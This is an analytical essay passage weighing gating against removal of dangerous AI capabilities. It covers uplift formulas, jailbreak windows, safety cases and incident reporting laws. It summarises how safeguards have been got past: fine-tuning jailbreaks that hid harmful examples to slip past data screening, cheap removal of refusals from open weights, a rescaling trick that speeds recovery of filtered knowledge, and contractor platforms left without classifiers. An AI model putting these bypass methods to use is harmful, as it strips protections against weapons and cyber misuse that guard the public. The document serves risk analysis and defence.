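If U(open) is 800, U(closed) is 40 and U(removed) is 120, the break-even share is 80/760, or about 10.5%. The value of 800 is from the unguarded model in the earlier worked example. A U(closed) of 40 would require much stronger safeguards than the ones that doubled the time per request, which left an uplift of 300.

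With four universal jailbreaks a year, each open for 15 days, φ is about 15% and the gated risk is about 155, so removal is better. Gating becomes the better choice if the developer halves the time each jailbreak stays open, which lowers φ to about 8% and the gated risk to about 100. The risks of gating and removal are equal when each jailbreak stays open for about ten days.

The answer depends heavily on how much the removal actually removed:

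| Share of U(open) left after removal | U(removed) | Break-even φ |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32 | None, because removal is always better |
| 15% | 120 | 10.5% |
| Half | 400 | 47% |
| Five-sixths | 667 | 82% |

The last row is roughly what Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro would imply, since removing the security material undid about a sixth of the improvement in exploit scores. Uplift may not fall in proportion to test scores, but a removal that weak would be the better choice only if gating failed for most of the year.

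A mild reduction in training data may achieve even less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, an open-weight model. They compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but not the same data cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut.

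The formula also treats a 15-day window as worth 15/365 of a full year's uplift. That is probably too high for biology, where most of the expected harm comes from people who persist for many months. If an open window were worth half as much, U(open) would be 400 and the break-even share 22%. In hacking, attackers might save up targets and attack them all while a jailbreak works. If this doubled the value of a window, the break-even share would drop to about 5%.

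Developers are also more likely to underestimate φ than to overestimate it, because they can count only the jailbreaks they know about. In the earlier example, where one group secretly used a jailbreak for 90 days, the exposed share was 25%, which would put the gated risk at 230.

### Hosted models

The terms change with who controls the weights and who can retrain them:

| Setting | φ | U(open) | U(closed) | U(removed) |
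|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fine-tuning | Depends on jailbreaks and repairs | Full ability, until repair | Low, with every layer working | Steady, because users can't retrain |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Higher, because customers can train refusals away | Higher if customers also train for skill | Higher if classifiers miss what the model no longer refuses | Higher, especially after unlearning |
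| Open weights | Close to 100%, permanently | Limited mainly by hardware | Hardly matters | Rises once someone publishes a restored copy |
| Stolen weights | Close to 100% for the thief | Depends on the thief, unless the weights leak further | Hardly matters to the thief | Depends on the thief's data and skill |

Even unlearning may remain reasonably effective if the model is not fine-tuned. U(removed) still depends on which tools the developer allows, because a model that can search may find the missing facts. Examples in the prompt can also help the model. O'Brien and colleagues improved their filtered models' answers by placing 16 solved questions before the real one. Adding circuit breaking made those models resistant to this method.

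Some companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a hosted model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used this service to attack models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They hid a small number of harmful examples among harmless ones, which got past the systems that screen training data. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The fine-tuned models scored close to the maximum for how fully they answered 60 harmful prompts. Three of the four OpenAI models that were checked for this also kept their general knowledge.

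Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts were much simpler than a real weapons project. Fine-tuning also changes only the model, so the developer can still run classifiers on every exchange and ban the customer. φ therefore rises in this setting but needn't reach 100%.

Data filtering is more robust here than unlearning. To restore a filtered subject, a customer would have to upload a large amount of text about it, which a screening system should detect much more easily than a hundred bad examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites attacks on leading unlearning methods that needed as few as ten unrelated examples. Screening can't stop such an attack if the examples contain nothing objectionable.

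### Open weights

Publishing the weights removes every layer of the gate except refusal training. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which refusal training was hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again a few times.

Someone who wants a model that never refuses can train the refusals away, and the price has stayed low as models have grown:

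- *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recalls that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing.
- Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports an evaluation from April 2026 in which less than $500 of computing cut refusals by the far larger Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5%.
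- Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was near zero. It kept its scores on difficult science questions.

*Guardrails Under Test*, published by CTC at West Point, describes a benchmark in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Someone had already stripped the guardrails from two of the models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests, as intended. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

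Most attackers won't need to do this work themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model and publish the result for everyone else to download. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps them off home computers, but someone can host a stripped copy and sell access. Running one is also affordable. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network would cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

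In the formula, φ is then almost 1, and U(closed) adds almost nothing to the total. If a stripped copy appears a week after release, the gated risk in the worked example is about 785 in the first year and 800 a year after that. Improving the safeguards tenfold, so that U(closed) falls from 40 to 4, would lower the first-year figure by less than one unit.

Publishing a model can also increase the risk from hosted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models without being observed by the company that runs them. A developer that publishes a small model and sells access to a larger, similar one should therefore expect a higher φ for the larger model.

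#### How long removal lasts

Removal still protects an open-weight model until someone restores the capability and shares the result. If this happens nine months after release and the restored copy is as dangerous as the original, the risk is 290 in the first year (0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 800) and 800 a year afterwards.

A delay of several months can cover much of the period in which a release adds danger, because uplift includes only what attackers couldn't get elsewhere. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once another open model is equally capable, restoring the removed capabilities in this one gives attackers little new. Gating also protects the public for only a limited time, because a closed model's safeguards matter much less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

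How long removal would last is very uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of training steps, even when the method was designed to resist this. Maiwald and colleagues reversed a protein model's filtering for less than $80, so for such models the delay might be a few days. The filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models lasted much longer under attack, but a newer study disputes what this proves.

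*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. A language model determines which words to connect by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the queries by eight and dividing the keys by eight leaves the model's answers unchanged, but further training then changes the two sets at different speeds, which can make the model learn faster.

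Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and then trained it on biology questions for 293 steps. It reached 69.3% accuracy on those questions, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for rescaling.

Their results on new questions support a weaker conclusion. The rescaled model scored 54.0%, the unfiltered model 60.0%, and the filtered model without rescaling 45.3%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the six-point gap between the rescaled and unfiltered models is uncertain. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how the questions are written, a known weakness of this benchmark. Still, if such a simple change speeds up recovery this much, a test with a single training recipe can badly underestimate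 U(removed).

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets the model without its classifiers, monitoring or account checks, and can remove its refusals as cheaply as anyone with an open model. Other users still face the full gate, and the thief may keep the copy private. The overall risk depends on how likely theft is and what the thief would do with the model.

Even a small chance of theft can decide the comparison. Suppose that φ is 8%, so that gating has the lower risk, 100 against 120. Suppose also that a thief gets the full 800 from the gated model but only 300 from the other one, because restoring the removed capability takes data and skill. If *q* is the chance of a theft at the start of the year, the two risks are:

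Gating: 100 + 700*q*

Removal: 120 + 180*q*

The risks of gating and removal are equal when *q* is about 4%. The calculation assumes that the thief spreads the weights, or can do as much harm alone as all the other attackers together. Many of the groups able to steal a leading model could also afford to collect the missing data, which would raise the 300 toward 800 and weaken the case for removal.

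### How each protection fails

A jailbreak of a hosted model can spread in a day because anyone can copy the prompt. The developer can respond nearly as fast by retraining a classifier or withdrawing the model.

Recovering a removed capability from published weights takes longer than bypassing a gate, and the developer usually can't see it happening. The developer may learn of it only when a restored copy appears in public, and by then no repair is possible. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for such copies and building traceable marks into the weights, but they acknowledge that these methods don't restore the developer's ability to see how people use the model.

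The difference also affects whether a developer can correct for a wrong risk estimate. If a hosted model with filtered training data retains more dangerous knowledge than expected, the developer can put a classifier in front of it within days, while filtering the data again would require repeating pretraining. After an open release, neither measure affects the copies people have already downloaded, so the developer can't correct for an underestimate of U(removed).

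Delaying the release of the weights gives a developer time to find dangerous capabilities that removal missed while it can still address them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

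Refusals can also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode them, much as it can restore unlearned knowledge.

### What legitimate users lose

Gating inconveniences people whose harmless requests look dangerous. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse jailbreak attempts, with no other safeguard, reduced their success rate from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But the model then refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, up from about 20%. Ordinary questions rarely resemble jailbreaks, and Anthropic's best classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of normal traffic, though biologists and security professionals are blocked far more often than other users.

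A model that relied on what users say about themselves would block fewer researchers but would be easy to deceive. In the terrorism benchmark, compliance rose from 17% to 42% for the same technical content when the stated purpose was research instead of harm. Vetted access avoids this problem for people with a recognised employer but works much less well for independent researchers or small laboratories that can't easily prove their purpose. All users of a gated service must also accept some monitoring.

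Removal spares users identity checks, and anyone can run a published model privately. But it takes the capability away from everyone, including the people with the best reasons to use it, and verifying their identity can't restore it. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data, the resulting model's answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct and a quarter as coherent and relevant, while its answers to ordinary requests were not noticeably worse.

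A developer has two partial remedies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a hosted model a database of the missing facts, which restores reference knowledge better than practised skill. The developer could also keep an unfiltered version for vetted users. This is affordable when the two versions differ only in later training, as Moonshot's did, but filtering the pretraining data would require a second pretraining run.

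The balance differs between fields. In cybersecurity, vetted defenders get far more from GPT-6 Astra than ordinary users do, and removing the ability from the model would deny it to them too. According to Maier, Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. In biology, few people have a legitimate need for the details of making a particular virus more transmissible.

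### Choosing one or combining them

The argument for gating is stronger for hosted models whose dangerous skill is hard to separate from a useful one, as hacking is from programming. Trying to remove the skill would either leave most of it in place or ruin the product, while a developer that controls the servers can fix flaws in the gating. This argument depends on the developer finding and closing jailbreaks quickly and keeping the weights secure.

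Removal makes more sense when the danger lies in specialised facts that few legitimate users need, and for any model whose weights will become public. It does not depend on a response team, and no prompt can retrieve a fact that the model never learned. For open weights, even a weak removal is better than a gate that someone will dismantle within days. But if U(removed) is still too high, the developer can only keep the model hosted or not release it.

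Most developers of hosted models can use both removal and gating, by filtering out the most specialised dangerous material and gating what remains. In the worked example, jailbreaking such a model would yield an uplift of 120 instead of 800. While no jailbreak works, the uplift depends on whether the two protections miss the same things.

The safeguards alone cut uplift from 800 to 40, a factor of 20. If they cut the uplift that remains after removal by the same factor, it falls from 120 to 6. But the surviving ability might include all the help that the safeguards already let through, in which case uplift stays at 40.

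| φ | Gating alone | Removal alone | Both, with independent failures | Both, with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 120 | 15 | 46 |
| 15% | 155 | 120 | 23 | 52 |

Combining the two protections leaves less risk than using either alone, even with complete overlap, but a developer who assumed the protections were independent would underestimate the risk by more than half.

Gating and removal are likely to share many of the same gaps. A developer may use the same list of dangerous topics to filter its training data and to train its classifiers, so a topic missing from the list gets past both. The ability that survives filtering also tends to come from general knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an ordinary experiment, and classifiers rate requests for that kind of help as harmless. Publication or theft of the model's weights is a more complete failure, because it takes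 away the entire gate and leaves only the removal.

The developer can find this overlap only by testing the filter and the safeguards together. That means measuring how much useful help the filtered model still gives behind its safeguards, then repeating the test with a working jailbreak and after fine-tuning.

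## Safety cases for safeguards expected to fail at some point

A developer can defend the release of a gated model by claiming either that the safeguards will keep attackers from reaching the dangerous capability, or that expected harm will stay below a stated limit even though the safeguards will sometimes fail. One universal jailbreak disproves the first claim, but the second can still hold if the developer allowed for such jailbreaks in advance and closes them in time.

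Anthropic no longer makes the first claim. In its June 2026 statement about Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspected that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that its layers of defence reduced Fable's risk to about that of models already on the market. This is a version of the second claim, but it compares Fable with other models instead of setting a limit on risk.

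Clymer and colleagues develop the second claim in detail in a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They use the uplift model to estimate harm, then explain why that estimate is cautious enough and what the developer will do if it rises.

### The argument and its premises

The conclusion is that the model does not raise one class of risk above a threshold, *T*, measured in expected harm. It rests on three claims:

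1. The model could raise the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. As long as the safeguards and the developer's response policies are in place, the risk from that route stays below *T*.
3. The developer will keep them in place for as long as the model is available.

The second claim needs the most support. The developer must estimate the risk today and the risk a month from now if every safeguard stopped working immediately. If the second estimate is below *T*, and the developer can notice the failure and repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month, the risk never reaches *T* even if every safeguard fails.

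#### Do the test requests represent real ones?

Experts on the threat write the harmful requests that the red team tries to get answered. If real attackers need answers that are easier to extract than these, the test will overstate how much the safeguards slow them down. Some answers can be much harder to extract than others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge that tested an earlier version of the company's classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight.

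Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or that look almost harmless. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This is practical when experts have identified one main route to harm, but it is much harder in cybersecurity, where there are many. Anthropic acknowledges that even for weapons, its protection is weaker against approaches it didn't focus on.

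#### Are the testers at least as able as the attackers?

The testers should be more competent on average than individual novices. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers can use whatever a novice attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks from black markets. Anthropic's bounty programme offers a similar incentive, and in 2025 it paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if a skilled person needed 50 hours to find one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a maximum of $45,000.

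Even with good incentives, a developer's testers may miss what outsiders would find. *Claude 4 You* reports that FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 in six hours that Anthropic had missed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic aims for its internal red team to outperform all its bounty participants combined.

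A novice doesn't need to be as skilled as these outsiders, because the outsiders may publish the jailbreaks they find. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting testers search for published jailbreaks after release. Assuming that all safeguards could fail at once addresses it better, because that assumption also covers jailbreaks that no tester found. But it makes the argument depend mostly on the speed of the response instead of on the red team.

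#### Are the tested safeguards the ones in use?

Some safeguards are easier to test separately. Repeated bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues let them keep their accounts and add a time penalty for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, but in the test it also retrains them whenever a tester gets three requests answered. Otherwise a tester with a new jailbreak could get every answer in one sitting, but the experts in this example judge that a real novice would benefit from no more than three answers a day.

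Even a well-designed test of safeguards provides no evidence about places where they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw the problem in the usual records.

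Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of which came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that similar unknown problems were now more likely.

In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic described checking for this kind of fault by sending identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. But it had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms. The third claim in the safety case, that safeguards stay in place, therefore depends on a complete list of the ways people can reach the model.

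#### Are the estimates cautious enough?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Some inputs are little more than educated guesses. For new kinds of biological weapon, thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated in August a 1% to 10% chance that a given group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used. The product of the three high values is 400 times the product of the three low ones, and thezvi thinks several of the ranges are too low.

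Choosing a pessimistic value for every input may make the final estimate so high that it blocks releases that pose little danger. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations risk "crying wolf". They argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, and that readers should be cautious when the conclusion depends on its details. A developer can show whether it does by reporting how far each input would have to change before the risk crossed *T*. If doubling the number of attackers would push the risk past *T*, the case is weak whatever the central estimate.

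Risk estimates are still uncertain when they are stated in words instead of numbers. After discovering the contractor problem, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". As thezvi points out, these terms have no strict definition, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

#### Does testing continue after release?

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the model is available. Testers may spend months on one approach, and the developer updates its risk estimate as results come in. Anthropic's bounty programme does part of this, and averaged more than 100 active participants a month between May 2025 and February 2026. But participants attack a fixed set of eight biology questions, so they may not notice a jailbreak that works better on other requests.

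Monitoring real use has proved harder. By February 2026 Anthropic had given its offline monitoring lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on hidden forums and black markets. The firms had found no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic noted that there might be none or that the firms might not have got into the right forums and markets.

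### What happens if every safeguard fails at once

Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then used a simulation to test whether it was short enough. The simulation works as follows:

1. Novice attackers start at random times during the deployment. At first, each one's chance of success follows the slow curve for the safeguarded model.
2. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and all the safeguards stop working.
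3. For each attacker already at work, the simulation finds the point on the faster, pre-mitigation curve with the same chance of success. The attacker continues along that curve from there.
4. The simulation repeats this many times and records how the annual rate of harm changes after the jailbreak.

With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak. A developer that responded within one month would have two months to spare.

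The three-month figure depends on the settings, and the shape of the success curve matters a great deal. In the earlier worked example, 20 attackers a year each stop after 100 days, and safeguards double the time per request. The harm figures here cover all harm from their attacks, including what they could have done without the model. If the chance of success grows steadily with time, annual harm is 500 before the jailbreak. It jumps to 1,000 on the first day of the jailbreak because every attacker immediately makes progress twice as fast.

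Now suppose that the chance grows with the *square* of the time spent, reaching the same 5% after 100 days with an unguarded model. Most of an attacker's chance of success then comes late in the project, and the harm rises more gradually:

| Time | Annual rate of harm |
|---|---|
| Before the jailbreak | 250 |
| Just after the jailbreak | 500 |
| 30 days later | 755 |
| 60 days later | 920 |
| 100 days later | 1,000 |

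With a threshold of 800, the developer would have about 37 days to respond in the second case and no time in the first. A developer that relies on a long delay therefore needs evidence that attackers can't gain much in their first few weeks.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract new attackers, and some existing ones might have been waiting for it, so the simulation may underestimate the risk. But the published pseudo-code also mistakenly double-counts the progress attackers made before the jailbreak, which would make the risk appear to cross the threshold too early.

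### How often is a jailbreak open long enough?

A developer can also compare repair times with harm latency. If an open window has the same chance of closing each day and the average window is *d* days, the chance that one lasts longer than *L* days is e^(−L/d). This gives the 1.8% in the earlier illustrative example, where windows average 15 days and an attacker needs 60 days of help.

With four universal jailbreaks a year, a window that long occurs 0.073 times a year, or about once in 14 years. An attacker would also have to be ready to use the window, and would probably still fail.

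This looks reassuring, but small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| Assumptions | Long enough windows per year | About once every |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days open on average, 60 days of help needed | 0.073 | 14 years |
| 30 days open on average | 0.54 | 22 months |
| Only 30 days of help needed | 0.54 | 22 months |
| One of the four stays secret, for 90 days on average | 0.57 | 21 months |
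| Only one day of help needed | 3.7 | 14 weeks |

#### Collecting the answers in a day

The last row would apply to an attacker who could ask every important question at once, save the answers and do the laboratory work later. Fixing the jailbreak or banning the account would then come too late. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but thinks people with months to spend would gain far more from ongoing advice than from one set of answers. For example, a novice whose cells die in the seventh week couldn't have asked about that exact failure at the start.

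thezvi is less convinced, because an attacker may be stuck on just one or two steps, and a single conversation could be enough to solve them. This seems plausible for someone with laboratory experience, and less so for a complete novice, who doesn't yet know which steps will fail. A capable model could also list the most common failures in advance, which would reduce the advantage of asking later.

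Anthropic's public challenge provides some evidence that collecting all the answers in a day is difficult. Even people who already had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one. At three hours each, 40 answers would take 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour days. But the last question may have been unusually hard, the classifiers have changed since, and a better jailbreak might need no adjustment between questions.

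#### Harm within hours

The last row may be the normal case in cybersecurity, because an attacker with a working exploit can use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues' argument does not cover threats this fast.

A safety case for cyber misuse therefore needs support that doesn't depend on fixing a jailbreak before the first attack. The developer could show that a jailbreak unlocks too little to matter, that each request still takes so much effort that attackers gain little, or that defenders will have fixed the software flaws most valuable to attackers before the public gets the model.

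#### Jailbreaks nobody reports

In the table, one secret jailbreak a year makes long windows almost eight times as frequent, even if the developer fixes the other three jailbreaks as quickly as before.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak long before bounty hunters or people who publish jailbreaks online did. In February 2026 Anthropic called such an early discovery "plausible", but added that most known jailbreaks reduce the model's abilities and that many exploit the same weaknesses, so fixing one may also block unreported ones. The contractor incident was not a jailbreak, but it shows how long a failure can last when nothing draws attention to it. The classifiers were off for eleven months, more than ten times the response period in the safety case.

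### Restricting a model that people depend on

A firm deadline prevents very long windows, provided that the developer knows about the jailbreak. If the developer always closes a known jailbreak or restricts the model within 30 days, the window cannot last 60 days. But if repairs take 15 days on average, about one jailbreak in seven would still be open after 30 days. With four jailbreaks a year, the developer would have to restrict its model about once every 22 months. A safety case that relies on the deadline is credible only if the developer would actually impose those restrictions.

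There are reasons to doubt that it would, since a leading model earns a great deal of money and customers build products on it. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the company objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. That position is consistent with the safety case, because a narrow jailbreak might leave the risk well below *T*. The objection also shows how much pressure a company would face to conclude that a jailbreak is narrow.

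Anthropic's written policies leave room for discretion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. But Anthropic calls the responses to jailbreaks in its 2025 safeguards report, such as more powerful classifiers and larger bounties, potential actions "rather than commitments".

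A developer can make restricting a model less disruptive by preparing to restrict only part of its use. Anthropic already separates Fable's public users from Mythos's vetted ones. If a jailbreak made Fable too dangerous in biology, the company could block all biology questions from the public while still answering their other questions and serving vetted users. That would be a much easier decision than switching the model off. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before release, so that the developer knows it can act within the time it has claimed.

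Restricting access makes vetted users a larger part of the remaining risk. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its weapons classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Government customers with security clearances could use a separate version. An attacker could steal or misuse any exempt account.

The Next Web reports a second incident on the contractor platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure came before detection.

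### What developers have published

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic declines to set a numerical limit on risk, saying there are no solid real-world statistics for estimating the risk of AI-assisted weapons attacks. It interprets its own standard as a duty to identify the most likely routes to such weapons and put "significant obstacles" in the way. This is closer to a list of precautions than to a proof that risk is below some level.

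In the report, Anthropic expected to close many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, though attacks that exposed a basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix. If it learned of a change that weakened its argument, a named officer would investigate and act within 30 days. It also expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

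In the exposed-share formula, a share of one day in ten to one day in five corresponds to about 38 to 81 jailbreak-days a year. At ten days per repair, that allows roughly four to eight public universal jailbreaks a year. A single jailbreak that took two months to fix would use up most of the allowance. The same share could consist of many one-day windows or one window of more than a month, and the long window would be far more useful to someone making a weapon. The safety case therefore needs to limit the longest window as well as the share.

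Anthropic had some evidence that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half. Training a classifier on these variations cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. On one set of biology questions, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

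In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for these safeguards since their launch in May 2025, which was better than it had estimated. But the jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The February report's section on rapid response no longer gives a number of days. Slow repair matters even when a jailbreak is private, because an attacker may have found the same one.

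Anthropic uses numerical thresholds for capability. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as a group that had only the internet, which was below the company's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. Such figures help to decide when a model needs safeguards, but they don't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

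OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on judgement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and an internal advisory group reviews the evidence before the company's leaders decide. Under the 2025 update of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model that has reached a critical capability level is generally released. Neither framework sets a numerical limit on residual risk or a deadline for closing a jailbreak.

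#### Who checks the argument

In all these cases, the developer writes the argument, decides whether it is good enough, and stands to gain from the release. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not requested one by the August report. One of Anthropic's own models did review that report's section on misaligned models, but this review was not independent because Anthropic made the reviewer.

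Government testers provide some outside pressure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with challenging its standards of evidence and plans for monitoring and rapid response. The institutes can advise Anthropic but don't decide whether its argument is sufficient. Anthropic (June 2026) proposed giving a government agency that kind of power. Developers would have to test their models, show how they had reduced the risks and publish the results, and the agency could act on what it found.

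Outside review would help most with the parts of the safety case that depend on expert judgement, such as whether the requests are representative. It would help less with finding a forgotten platform or a secret jailbreak, unless the reviewers could inspect the company's systems.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million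 for a first violation.

These deadlines are for notifying the government, and neither law sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks would not need to be reported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A universal jailbreak that the developer fixes before anyone is hurt would probably not qualify.

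California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If someone had misused a model through the contractor platforms in May 2025, and Anthropic had found out only when it discovered the gap in April 2026, a report 15 days later would still have been on time.
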